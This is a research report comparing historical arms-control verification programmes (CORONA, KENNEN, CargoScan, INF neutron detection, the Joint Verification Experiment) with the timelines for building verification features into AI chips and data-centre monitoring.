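The programme's problems began on 21 January 1959, before any launch. When technicians powered up the upper stage for a test, it behaved as if it were in flight, blowing the bolts that held it to the rocket below and firing its small rockets while still on the pad. Engineers found the fault within days.

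None of the next 12 launches brought anything back. The programme was presented to the public as a series of scientific flights called Discoverer. Discoverer II reached orbit in April 1959, but a programming error made it eject its capsule too early, and the capsule came down near the Norwegian islands of Spitsbergen. Discoverer III fell into the Pacific with four mice aboard. In August 1959 a faulty spin rocket left Discoverer V's capsule pointing the wrong way when its braking rocket fired. This pushed the capsule into a higher orbit, where it was found early the next year.

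Eight of the 12 launches carried cameras. Four of those never reached orbit, and three had camera or film failures. On the eighth, Discoverer XI in April 1960, the camera finally exposed all its film, but the capsule was lost on the way down.

These were the main technical problems and their solutions:

| Problem | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites missed orbit | The rocket was imprecise and the planned orbit very low, so an error of 1.1 degrees was enough to ruin a flight | Engineers cut weight, reportedly with tin snips and files; a stronger upper stage came later |
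| Cameras jammed | Acetate film tore in a vacuum | Kodak supplied polyester film, which worked on its first flight in April 1960 |
| Spacecraft got too cold | To save weight, it had no active temperature control | Engineers changed the pattern of paint on its skin |
| Capsules pointed the wrong way during descent | The small rockets that spun them for stability failed or exploded | Jets of cold gas replaced the rockets |
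| Aircraft missed capsules in practice drops | Parachutes fell too fast, at about 33 feet per second | A new parachute fell more slowly, giving pilots time for several passes |

Bissell described how hard it was to find the causes of these failures. After a failed test flight, engineers can usually question the pilot or examine the aircraft. The CORONA team had only radio readings from a satellite that never came back. They guessed the cause, changed something and launched again, and in Bissell's words, "if it fails again you know you've inferred wrong".

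The team stopped launching twice, from November 1959 to February 1960 and again after Discoverer XI. During the first pause, outside consultants recommended testing each component repeatedly before assembly. Bissell had to ask for more money for these tests in January, after the work had started. The team had tried to save time by testing whole satellites in orbit, but it probably lost some of that time by discovering only then that individual parts didn't work.

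Discoverer XII carried instruments to diagnose the recovery problem, but it failed to reach orbit. Discoverer XIII, launched on 10 August 1960, carried no film, but a ship's crew recovered its capsule from the sea. Discoverer XIV, launched on 18 August, carried a camera. It nearly tumbled during its first orbits and used up much of its control gas before it steadied. An Air Force plane caught the capsule in mid-air on the third pass. The film covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together.

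CORONA remained unreliable after that success. By early August 1961 the team had flown 17 cameras and recovered usable pictures from only four. The next major version, which had two cameras for three-dimensional pictures, flew 26 times between February 1962 and December 1963, and the team recovered film from 20 of those flights. CORONA therefore took around four years from approval to become dependable, compared with two and a half years to its first success.

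CORONA's low success rate was tolerable because each successful flight was so valuable. The first four covered nearly half of the total area of interest. But an inspectorate could not accept a network tap that worked only a quarter of the time, because a host could cheat during an outage and blame the equipment.

### What made it fast

The 30 months leave out a lot of earlier work. RAND had studied satellites since 1946 and produced a detailed reconnaissance design in 1954. Lockheed had been under contract for WS-117L for over a year before CORONA existed, and the tracking stations built for WS-117L were ready for the first launch. The camera was developed from ones the United States had flown over the Soviet Union on balloons.

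The rockets also came from other programmes. The first stage was the Thor missile, and the upper stage used an engine developed for a bomber. Engineers still had to invent a way to bring a capsule back from orbit, which nobody had done before, but they didn't have to invent everything else at the same time.

The management team was small. James Plummer, Lockheed's programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Corona Comes in From the Cold*, 1995) that about 30 people formed the core group working on the payload. Lockheed's total eventually grew to about 300, and each subcontractor had roughly 50. Plummer recalled making a decision at two in the morning, having engineers on the design by eight and having the part in the workshop that afternoon. On the government side, Bissell and Air Force general Osmond Ritland settled most questions between themselves.

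Secrecy helped because hardly anyone outside the programme could interfere. McDonald (1995), in *CORONA*, estimates that perhaps three to five senior members of Congress took part in approving it. But secrecy also slowed some of the engineering. Specialists working on the temperature problem weren't allowed to know what was inside the shell. The cover story required real scientific flights, which used up rockets. Launch crews at Vandenberg in California had to wait for gaps between trains so that passengers wouldn't see the unusual payload. A small team with authority to decide would be worth copying for AI verification devices, but secrecy would make it harder for a rival to trust the result.

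The programme had high priority because the need was great. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, which ended the flights over its territory, and American politicians were arguing about a supposed "missile gap". The government always found the money in the end, but Greer's account casts doubt on Air & Space Forces Magazine's description of CORONA's budget authority as unlimited. Bissell told the contractors in March 1958 that the project was broke, and he later had to go back to the President because the original estimate had left out the cost of the Thor rockets.

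The government also kept CORONA going after failures that would have ended most programmes, though senior officials discussed cancelling it more than once. The space probes in Tate's review suggest that rushing a complex mission makes failure more likely, and CORONA fits that pattern. The government got its satellite quickly because it was willing to pay for a dozen failed launches.

Related satellite programmes did much worse than CORONA. The government abandoned LANYARD, a sharper camera managed under the same programme, after three flight attempts in 1963, of which only one was partly successful. Samos never delivered a useful scanning system. Judging crash programmes by CORONA alone would make them look faster and less risky than they were.

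### Pictures in minutes instead of days

In August 1968 a CORONA satellite photographed Soviet forces preparing to invade Czechoslovakia, but the film was still in orbit when they invaded. According to *The Second Great Divide* (Temple 2015), a capsule might not come down until several days after the satellite took a picture, and processing and analysis took several more days.

The Space Review's *The long road to near-real-time satellite reconnaissance* dates the first US recommendation for near-real-time satellite pictures to April 1963. The first satellite to provide them, KENNEN, launched on 19 December 1976 and became operational on 20 January 1977, almost 14 years after the recommendation.

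The basic obstacle was the lack of a good electronic camera. The only available alternative, scanning film in orbit, was slow. The head of the Samos programme calculated that a film-return satellite could photograph 100 targets a day for three days and deliver all the pictures three days after recovery, while a scanning satellite would need 40 days of reliable operation to deliver as many. By late 1962 the Air Force had dropped three of its four most promising alternatives to film, and the fourth soon disappointed.

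In 1963 a CIA engineer, Leslie Dirks, saw early work on electronic image sensors at Bell Labs, which wanted them for videophones. The technology barely existed, but Dirks thought it might be ready for a satellite in about a decade, which turned out to be a good forecast.

The other obstacle was disagreement over what to build. The CIA wanted to wait for electronic sensors, while the Air Force wanted to put a better film scanner on an existing satellite. Expert panels gave conflicting advice. In April 1971 the committee in charge chose the scanner, but in September the White House cancelled it and chose the CIA's design.

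| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Studies, sensor research and argument | April 1963 to September 1971 | 8 years 5 months |
| Development from go-ahead to operation | September 1971 to January 1977 | 5 years 4 months |

*Intersections in real time* reports that during KENNEN's first eight years, officials often said they needed faster pictures, especially after a crisis, but never clearly made them a priority. They couldn't even agree whether they needed a picture within an hour or within a few days. Those years therefore can't prove that a programme can be slow despite being a priority.

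The second stage is better evidence. KENNEN had a presidential decision behind it, yet it took more than twice as long as CORONA to go from approval to use. This was probably partly because the White House intended to limit spending. But the project also needed a separate set of relay satellites, new ground stations to process the images and a new kind of camera. Nobody had yet made the camera's sensor in 1963, so greater urgency then could not have made it available.

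Priority therefore seems to save the most time when engineers can build a system mainly from technology that already works. In this respect, network taps and re-execution of sampled work are closer to CORONA, while a new security feature that has to be invented, designed into a chip and manufactured is closer to KENNEN.

### From spying to treaty verification

CORONA began as an intelligence programme, and it took 12 years for satellite photography to become a formal part of arms control. In January 1965 the head of the National Reconnaissance Office answered the defence secretary's question about how satellites could help monitor arms-control agreements. Meanwhile, the resolution of the pictures improved from 40 feet to about 6, and missions grew from one day to 19. In 1968 an intelligence report could state flatly that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental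 missiles in the past year. Analysts were confident that CORONA would have photographed any that existed. Treaty verification needs negative findings like this, which a satellite can support only by covering a whole country repeatedly.

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", its own satellites and sensors. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or hide anything to impede verification.

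Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, said that confidence that intelligence could monitor compliance had enabled President Nixon to enter the talks and sign the agreements. Helms was speaking at the opening of a CORONA exhibition and had reason to praise the programme, but his claim is plausible because neither agreement allowed inspectors on the ground.

If the finish is the 1972 agreements instead of the first film, the development time changes enormously:

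| Clock starts | To first recovered film (August 1960) | To the agreements (May 1972) |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's first satellite study, 1946 | 14 years | 26 years |
| Air Force requirement, 1955 | 5 years | 17 years |
| WS-117L contract, October 1956 | 3 years 10 months | 15 years 7 months |
| CORONA approved, February 1958 | 2 years 6 months | 14 years 3 months |

CORONA was working throughout the extra 12 years, but for most of that time the two governments had no agreement to verify. By 1972 the Soviet Union also had its own photographic satellites, so it had something to gain from a promise not to interfere.

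CORONA was hardly used under the new arrangement. Its last satellite was launched on 25 May 1972, the day before the signing, and its last capsule came down on 31 May. A more powerful successor, HEXAGON, had been flying since June 1971. The technology that verifies an agreement may thus be a generation or two newer than the technology that made the agreement conceivable. The US government did not publicly acknowledge using satellites for verification until 1978.

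### What CORONA never had to do

The most important difference between CORONA and a device inside a data centre is that CORONA didn't need the other side's consent. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it. Five years later the United States was photographing Soviet territory from orbit anyway. The engineering proved quicker than persuading the other side, but it succeeded only because the satellite could fly over the country without landing in it, whereas a network tap has to be installed in the host's building.

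The Soviet Union also never examined the camera. When acetate film kept tearing, the Americans switched to polyester and launched again. They didn't have to prove to Soviet experts that the new film was harmless, or wait for those experts to repeat the tests. Both sides of the UK-Norway information barrier project, by contrast, had to understand and accept each part. A dozen failures in a host's data centre could leak secrets or interrupt business, so the host is unlikely to be as patient as Eisenhower was.

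Authentication was much easier for the same reason. Americans built the camera, caught the capsule and developed the film, so they had little reason to suspect that anyone had altered the pictures. They did worry that the Soviet Union might fool them with dummies on the ground, because the early pictures were so coarse, and this was one reason for keeping the programme secret. The 1972 promise not to deliberately hide things dealt with part of this problem, but only after better satellite pictures had made deception much easier to spot.

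The United States could act on CORONA's film without showing it to anyone. An AI agreement with many members would need evidence that other governments could check, because even a genuine picture convinces only those who trust the government that holds it. But a state that found a secret data centre might not want to reveal how it did so.

AI engineers can examine a failed tap in the laboratory to see what went wrong, whereas Bissell's team had to guess from radio signals. Laboratory development could therefore go faster than CORONA's, but getting the other side to approve the result would be slow.

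The AI equivalent of CORONA is unilateral detection of data centres. A state could search satellite images for large new buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and combine the images with other intelligence. It wouldn't need to develop the satellites, because governments and companies already operate them. It would still have to distinguish AI data centres from other industrial sites and find small or disguised ones. The negative finding of 1968 would be harder to repeat, because a data centre can look like a warehouse, while a missile complex has a distinctive layout.

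Satellite images can't show what the chips in a data centre are computing, at any resolution. Negotiators faced a similar limit in 1972. Satellites could count missile launchers but not warheads, so the negotiators restricted launchers. An AI agreement that relied on national technical means would also have to restrict something visible from outside, such as the number of large sites. Verifying more detailed limits would need devices inside the data centres. The cooperative systems that were deployed quickly are a better guide than CORONA's 30 months to how long those devices would take.

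### Dates and costs

John McMahon, a former senior manager at both the CIA and Lockheed, put the cost of CORONA at $850 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine gives no price year, but the figure is probably in 1958–1972 prices, because the magazine says it would run into billions in 1995 dollars. It seems to cover the whole programme, including 12 years of operation, so it greatly overstates the cost of the first 30 months.

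Greer and the National Reconnaissance Office both count 145 launches, while the magazine gives 130. The CIA's list of camera types adds up to 121, so the total of 145 probably includes test flights and related mapping missions. Based on 145 launches, the average cost per launch is about $5.9 million, including development.

| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
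|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | 1955 (WS-117L requirement); October 1957 (interim system) | October 1956 (WS-117L); early 1958 (CORONA) | August 1960 | August 1960 | No fixed total; 145 launches by May 1972 | Not found separately; $850 million for the whole programme | Included in the total | Included in the total | Not found; probably prices of 1958–1972 |
| KENNEN near-real-time satellite | April 1963 | July 1964 (first study contracts) | Not found | January 1977 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

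## Cooperative systems that were fielded quickly

CORONA was quick partly because no Soviet official had to approve it. But the United States and the Soviet Union quickly fielded some systems that did need the other side's approval. In December 1987, at a summit in Washington, they signed a treaty that led to an X-ray scanner for missiles and a neutron detector for telling one warhead from three. They also agreed there to measure each other's nuclear tests. The test measurements took nine months from the summit, the detector about two years, and the scanner about two years and four months.

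### Two missiles that looked alike

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km from Moscow, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still assembled the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the inspections, explains that the two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. Inspectors therefore had to tell them apart inside sealed canisters by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

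The United States chose CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar. A cable pulled the railcar through a building, where the machine sent high-energy X-rays through the canister to a row of detectors. The inspectors used the image to measure the length and diameter of the second stage.

Inspectors weren't allowed a full picture of the missile. *Arms Control Treaty Verification* (DeVolpi 1989) describes the scanner as imaging only selected parts of the rocket motor, and says that treaty instruments should collect only the necessary information. Scanning at the plant also protected warhead secrets, because the missiles left without their warheads. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues 1990) found that high-energy X-rays of a canister can reveal the dense core of any nuclear warhead inside it.

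### A three-month test bed and a two-year wait

In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia to study how inspectors could monitor a missile plant's gates and perimeter. In October 1986 the Soviet Union accepted intrusive on-site inspection in principle. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a report for the US Congress, Sandia didn't focus on a particular design until late 1986, when the Pentagon asked for a full-scale demonstration within three months.

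Sandia National Laboratories met the deadline largely by using ordinary parts. Its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes road scales like those highway departments use to catch overweight lorries, and infrared beams like those that open lift doors.

CargoScan took much longer than this simpler equipment. A month after the treaty was signed, the equipment for Votkinsk was still in research, development and acquisition. American inspectors began work there in July 1988 without the scanner. By June 1989 they had cameras, traffic gates and infrared sensors in use, but the Federation of American Scientists lists what CargoScan still needed:

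- Soviet approval of its technical documents
- a finished building, which Soviet engineers were constructing
- delivery from the United States, followed by operational and safety tests
- Soviet approval of the equipment and the operating procedures.

On 21 December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum on inspection procedures, including requirements for CargoScan. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the system ready.

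Soviet officials disagreed. In late February they raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep it in a building under American observation while their governments discussed the problem. On 9 March the Soviet side moved it out anyway, after opening the canister so the inspectors could look inside. Two more missiles left the same day without a scan.

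James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The Federation of American Scientists reports that after five days the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the scanner do everything the memorandum allowed. The inspectors were using the scanner by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

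| Clock starts | Time until CargoScan was in use (end of March 1990) |
|---|---|
| Sandia begins studying plant monitoring (late 1983) | Over 6 years |
| Pentagon orders the full-scale demonstration (late 1986) | Over 3 years |
| Treaty signed (December 1987) | 2 years 4 months |
| Treaty enters into force (June 1988) | 1 year 10 months |
| X-ray source installed (January 1990) | 2 to 3 months |

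The final dispute was mostly about how to run the machine and handle its data. Negotiators for an AI agreement could avoid a similar delay by deciding, before anyone ships a network tap, where it will store its records and who may operate it.

### Did the scanner make the treaty possible?

CargoScan has become a popular example of technology that made a treaty possible. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress says that the United States and the Soviet Union developed the scanner together and that it enabled the INF Treaty.

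The dates contradict this, because the two countries signed the treaty more than two years before the scanner was in use, and the inspectors worked without it for most of that time. The scanner was also American-made, although Soviet engineers put up its building and Soviet officials had to approve it.

A weaker version of the claim is plausible. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States signed and ratified the treaty intending to use the scanner, and didn't consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational without the scanner. The right to scan railcars, and confidence that engineers could build a suitable machine, may therefore have made the treaty easier to accept. In the meantime, the treaty also let inspectors look inside eight canisters a year. Governments might likewise sign an AI agreement before the devices are finished if they have a reasonable interim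 check and are confident the devices will work.

### One warhead or three

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and American negotiators worried that a canister at one of them might hide an SS-20. Unlike the missiles at the plant, these carried their warheads, one on an SS-25 and three on an SS-20.

Plutonium gives off neutrons, some of which escape through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors used them. In summer 1989 an American team visited one base of each type and recorded the neutrons coming from canisters known to hold each missile. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. At later inspections:

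1. The inspectors measured the neutrons outside each canister.
2. Both sides compared the reading with the benchmark.
3. If the two differed by no more than 50%, the missile counted as permitted. If they differed by more, the host had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random for the host to open.

Suppose an SS-25 gives a count of 100. Any reading from 50 to 150 would then pass, while three similar warheads would give about 300. An imprecise instrument can detect a difference that large, and it reveals less about the warhead's design than a precise one would. Shielding could hide some of the neutrons, but a host who relied on it would risk the inspectors choosing to open that canister.

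*Neutron detection as a tool to monitor the Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Marlow, 1991) calls the treaty's reference to radiation detection "a vague mention". After the signing, Sandia led a 12-month effort to finish the detector, and the same December 1989 memorandum set out how to use it. Both the Soviet Union and American export-control officials had to approve the detector. AI verification hardware could also need export approval if it contains advanced chips or security technology.

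The detector stayed in use long after the SS-20s were gone. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors under the START and New START treaties used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. The measurement was the same, so Sandia didn't need to design a new instrument. Under START, inspectors had to give the host one of nearly every item in the equipment set to buy or examine, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. The host could take the equipment apart, which helped with certification.

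*New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports the first use of a newer design in Russia, almost three decades after the original. A simple device for AI verification might also outlast the agreement that prompted it, if data-centre hardware doesn't change too much.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but in 1987 the United States still hadn't ratified it. The US government had repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces these accusations to a seismological error in which American analysts corrected for only about half of the difference in geology between the Nevada and Soviet test sites.

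President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates of nuclear test yields with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments record the cable's length over a few milliseconds, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. Analysts estimate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

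At the December 1987 summit, the two countries agreed to try their methods on one test in each country, in a project called the Joint Verification Experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* shows a Soviet flag going up at the Nevada site in January 1988. The governments signed the detailed agreement at a summit in Moscow at the end of May. The Nevada test followed on 17 August and the Soviet test, at Semipalatinsk, on 14 September. The tests took place 11 and 15 weeks after the detailed agreement, and about eight and nine months after the original decision.

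By August 1986 the United States had already tried CORRTEX in this arrangement four times in Nevada. The nine months therefore covered planning, negotiation, transport and drilling, but did not include inventing an instrument.

The results were slightly embarrassing for the American side because CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155–163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, Soviet seismic stations put it at 140 kilotons, the planned yield. If that was the true yield, CORRTEX was 11–16% too high, well within the 30% uncertainty the US government claimed for it. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements.

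The White House had hoped the experiment would show that CORRTEX worked. The experiment also gave evidence that the seismic methods the White House distrusted worked about as well, though two explosions can't establish the accuracy of either method. In February 1990 the US government stopped describing Soviet violations as "likely". In September, two years after the experiment and 16 years after the treaty was signed, the Senate unanimously approved the treaty.

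The James Martin Center credits the experiment with building the confidence that made ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine are more critical, because CORRTEX needs a hole drilled in advance and so can't detect a secret test. They quote a former Pentagon official who said opponents of a full test ban saw this limit as a virtue, since work on CORRTEX used up time that might have gone towards a ban. A successful demonstration on a declared AI workload could similarly draw attention away from the harder problem of finding undeclared ones.

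### Why they were quick

Each system had a deadline and a customer. Before the INF negotiations, American agencies had funded relatively little outside research into on-site monitoring, because decades of Soviet refusals had convinced them that it would never happen. When the Soviet position changed, the laboratories had to catch up. The Office of Technology Assessment judges that the laboratories responded well, thanks to their existing technology and modest earlier investment in longer-term research. To respond as quickly, AI laboratories will probably need some funding before an agreement looks likely.

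Leaders also gave the work unusual attention. The office of the secretary of defense ordered the three-month test bed, two summits set the timetable for the joint tests, and foreign ministers handled the dispute over the railcars at Votkinsk. That dispute took a month to settle, and it could have lasted much longer among technical staff.

The engineers could also use mostly familiar technology. CargoScan was a commercial name, and neutron counting was already well understood. In this respect the three systems resemble CORONA, which used existing rockets.

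The same government was slower when it hadn't decided exactly how it would use a device. It wanted to tag mobile missiles so that inspectors could recognise the legal ones, but it wasn't ready to propose and demonstrate a specific tag to the Soviets until December 1989, well into the START negotiations. Even then, research had focused on the tags and their readers, not on how inspectors would use them to get the information they needed.

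### Much simpler questions than AI poses

AI verification may not be fielded as quickly, mainly because these systems only had to make simple measurements. The scanner distinguished two known lengths, the neutron detector told one warhead from three, and CORRTEX compared one explosion's yield with an agreed limit. All three measured physical quantities that the host couldn't change with new software.

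The host can disguise what AI chips are computing much more easily, because it could change the software every day. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Janet Egan of the Center for New American Security says that it is becoming possible to tell training from inference using signals such as energy use, but perhaps not to tell which model is being trained.

AI verification also has no easy equivalent of opening the canister, because an inspector can recognise an SS-20 by sight but not a training run. The nearest substitute is re-executing a sample of the work. The earlier systems also operated on a smaller scale. CargoScan served one plant, and the joint experiment measured two explosions that both sides knew about in advance.

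Some questions about AI hardware are almost as simple as the missile ones, such as whether a declared cluster is switched off or whether more data is leaving a building than the parties agreed to. If an agreement required answers only to these questions, two to three years from signing to routine use would be a reasonable comparison. For a device that has to identify workloads, that is probably closer to a lower limit.

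### Dates and costs

I found no separate development costs for these systems. In 1990 the US Department of Energy spent about $130 million on research into cooperative verification, including about $75 million on monitoring nuclear tests, and the Defense Nuclear Agency spent another $35 million. Those sums also cover many other projects. The $1.8 million contract below was for operating the whole American monitoring site at Votkinsk, and the Federation of American Scientists doesn't say how many years it covered.

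| Case | Need stated | Funded work begun | First working prototype | First approved or operational use | Full deployment | Development cost | Purchase cost | Operating cost | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan X-ray scanner | Late 1983, for plant monitoring in general | Late 1983 for plant monitoring; scanner itself not found | Not found; test bed for plant monitoring built in three months from late 1986 | End of March 1990 | End of March 1990, at the one planned site | Not found | Not found | $1.8 million contract for the whole site | Not found; contract awarded in 1988 |
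| INF neutron detector | December 1987 | Not found; 12-month effort completed by December 1989 | By summer 1989 | Benchmark readings in summer 1989; procedures agreed December 1989 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Joint Verification Experiment | December 1987 | Not found; CORRTEX trials by August 1986 | CORRTEX by August 1986 | 17 August 1988 | 14 September 1988, after both planned tests | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

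## How building nuclear verification devices differs from adding features to commercial AI chips

Government laboratories and small contractors built most nuclear verification devices, usually in small numbers and often for a single customer. AI chips come from a few very rich companies that sell millions of them a year. These differences make some parts of the work faster and others slower, so no single multiplier can convert nuclear development times into estimates for AI chips.

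| Point of comparison | Nuclear devices | Features in AI chips | Effect on AI's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders and money | State laboratories and contractors on modest public budgets | A few rich companies | Faster if the companies want to do it |
| Production volume | Thousands a year at most for many devices | Millions a year | Faster |
| Starting point | Often a new design | Security features that companies already sell | Faster |
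| Repairs | Often a visit to the site | Software updates, except for flaws in the circuits | Faster, unless both sides must approve every update |
| Equipment already installed | Hundreds or thousands of old devices to replace | Tens of millions of chips without the new feature | Slower |
| Examination by both sides | Possible for a simple device | Impossible for a finished chip without destroying it | Much slower |
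| What the device measures | Physical quantities that stay the same | Workloads and chips that change every year | Slower |
| Finding flaws | A few specialists | AI tools as well as specialists | Faster testing, but also faster attacks |

### Who builds the feature, and why they would

The IAEA often has to wait for a government to volunteer money for a new device, and its 18,000 metal seals a year are too small a market to interest manufacturers. The chip industry has neither problem. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That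 is about as many chips every two days as the IAEA uses metal seals in a year.

However, chip companies don't yet have a strong reason to build verification features. They added today's security features because customers wanted to protect their data, whereas a treaty feature would help a foreign government check up on the customer. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Tim Fist suggests that the US government could give companies a commercial reason by letting them export more powerful chips if those chips had features that made them easier to govern, such as location checks. Engineers would then have a paying market before any treaty existed, which the warhead laboratories never had. But it would be hard to persuade China that a feature built to enforce American export rules was a neutral inspection device.

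It also helps that there are few companies to persuade, though perhaps more than Fist implies by saying that NVIDIA designs about 90% of AI chips. The Google chips that Broadcom shipped in that quarter had as much computing power as 2 million of NVIDIA's H100s. If NVIDIA supplied 90% of the world's new computing power, Google's chips would be at most a tenth of it, and the world would have bought the equivalent of at least 20 million H100s in three months. That is as much as Epoch AI estimates it had bought in total by the end of 2025. So at least NVIDIA and Google would have to adopt a feature, and probably Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei too.

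Fist estimates that fewer than 50 people do the engineering for AI verification. But many thousands work on closely related problems, such as extracting secret keys from chips, and companies could quickly move some of them to verification. Warhead verification could never add people this way, because few people may legally examine a warhead.

### What the chips can already do

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already sell chips with the sealed areas used for confidential computing, and an operator can often prove that a chip ran a particular program. But Janet Egan points out in the same interview that the operator has to choose to make the claim.

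NVIDIA also offers location checks. A computer at a known place sends a question to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The check works only while the chip's cryptographic key stays secret, because anyone who copied the key could use it in a different device placed where the chip is supposed to be.

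Engineers can build on these features, but companies didn't design them for a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that NVIDIA did not intend confidential computing on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings for years. Fist thinks today's features could support a workable system, but one that a determined cheater could easily break. Egan expects hardening them to take well over a year. Hardening most resembles the IAEA's vulnerability assessments, so existing features probably shorten the invention stage much more than the approval stage.

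Software updates could save a lot of time after approval. IAEA technicians sometimes have to wait for a reactor to shut down before they can reach a camera, but a chip company can send a repair to millions of chips at once. Attestation can then confirm which version each chip is running. However, updates can't fix flaws in the circuits themselves, and an update can carry a backdoor as easily as a repair, so both sides would want to examine each one first.

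### The two-year chip arithmetic

A feature that needs new circuits also can't be deployed until new chips are made. Fist explains that designers have to fix a chip's design about a year before manufacture begins. It then takes at least another year to make enough new chips to provide most of the world's computing power. The total is therefore at least two years, assuming the design is ready today.

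We can test the second year against data on the growth of the chip stock. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the growth in total computing power at 2.6 times a year. If every chip sold from the first day had the feature, its share of the stock after a year would be:

1 − 1/2.6 = 62%

The new chips would make up more than half of the total after about nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, and at that rate their share would be 70% after a year. On these figures, Fist's second year looks slightly too long.

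But a new generation doesn't replace the old one on its first day. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the change from Hopper to Blackwell, the next generation, which NVIDIA first shipped in late 2024. Blackwell brought in about 33% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of its revenue from AI computing in the next. Suppose chips with a verification feature took over at the same pace and made up all sales from the third quarter. If the stock starts at 100 and grows 2.6 times in the year, the result is:

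| Quarter | New computing power | Share of it with the feature | Total stock | Share of stock with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 33% | 127 | 7% |
| 2 | 34 | 70% | 161 | 20% |
| 3 | 44 | 100% | 205 | 37% |
| 4 | 55 | 100% | 260 | 51% |

So Fist's estimate of the second year is about right, and actual shipments also support it. By October 2025, NVIDIA had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. If each counts as 2.5 H100s, roughly what its specifications imply, they made up a little under half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by then.

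This result depends on favourable conditions. If the companies that adopted the feature sold only 70% of new computing power, chips with the feature would provide 35% of total computing power after a year instead of 51%. Epoch AI also suggests that new chips take one or two quarters after sale to be installed and used.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales stayed at last year's level, chips with the feature would take about 20 months to make up half of the stock, even if every new chip had it from the start. An agreement to limit AI could itself slow growth by reducing demand for new chips.

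Reaching half would also leave a lot of computing power uncovered, because companies will keep installing chips without the feature while they wait for the new design. On the table's figures, the computing power without the feature at the end of the two years would be more than three times today's total. Epoch AI gives a typical chip lifespan of three to six years, so most of those chips would stay in service for some time.

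A treaty would therefore need retrofit devices for the old chips, or a rule that keeps them out of large clusters. Either would be easier to organise because a few companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Fist adds that many people at the leading AI companies expect AI to be able to improve itself within 18 months. If they are right, new chips will arrive too late for the first agreement, which would have to rely on existing chips and any devices engineers can attach to them.

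### Why nobody can open a chip and check it

The British and Norwegian teams could each build their own copy of the information barrier and take its modules apart. Examiners can't inspect a leading AI chip this way because it has tens of billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) spread over dozens of layers. *Verification for International AI Governance* reports that no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. An examiner could in theory map the circuits by scanning each layer with a microscope and stripping it off to reach the next, but the chip could not be installed afterward.

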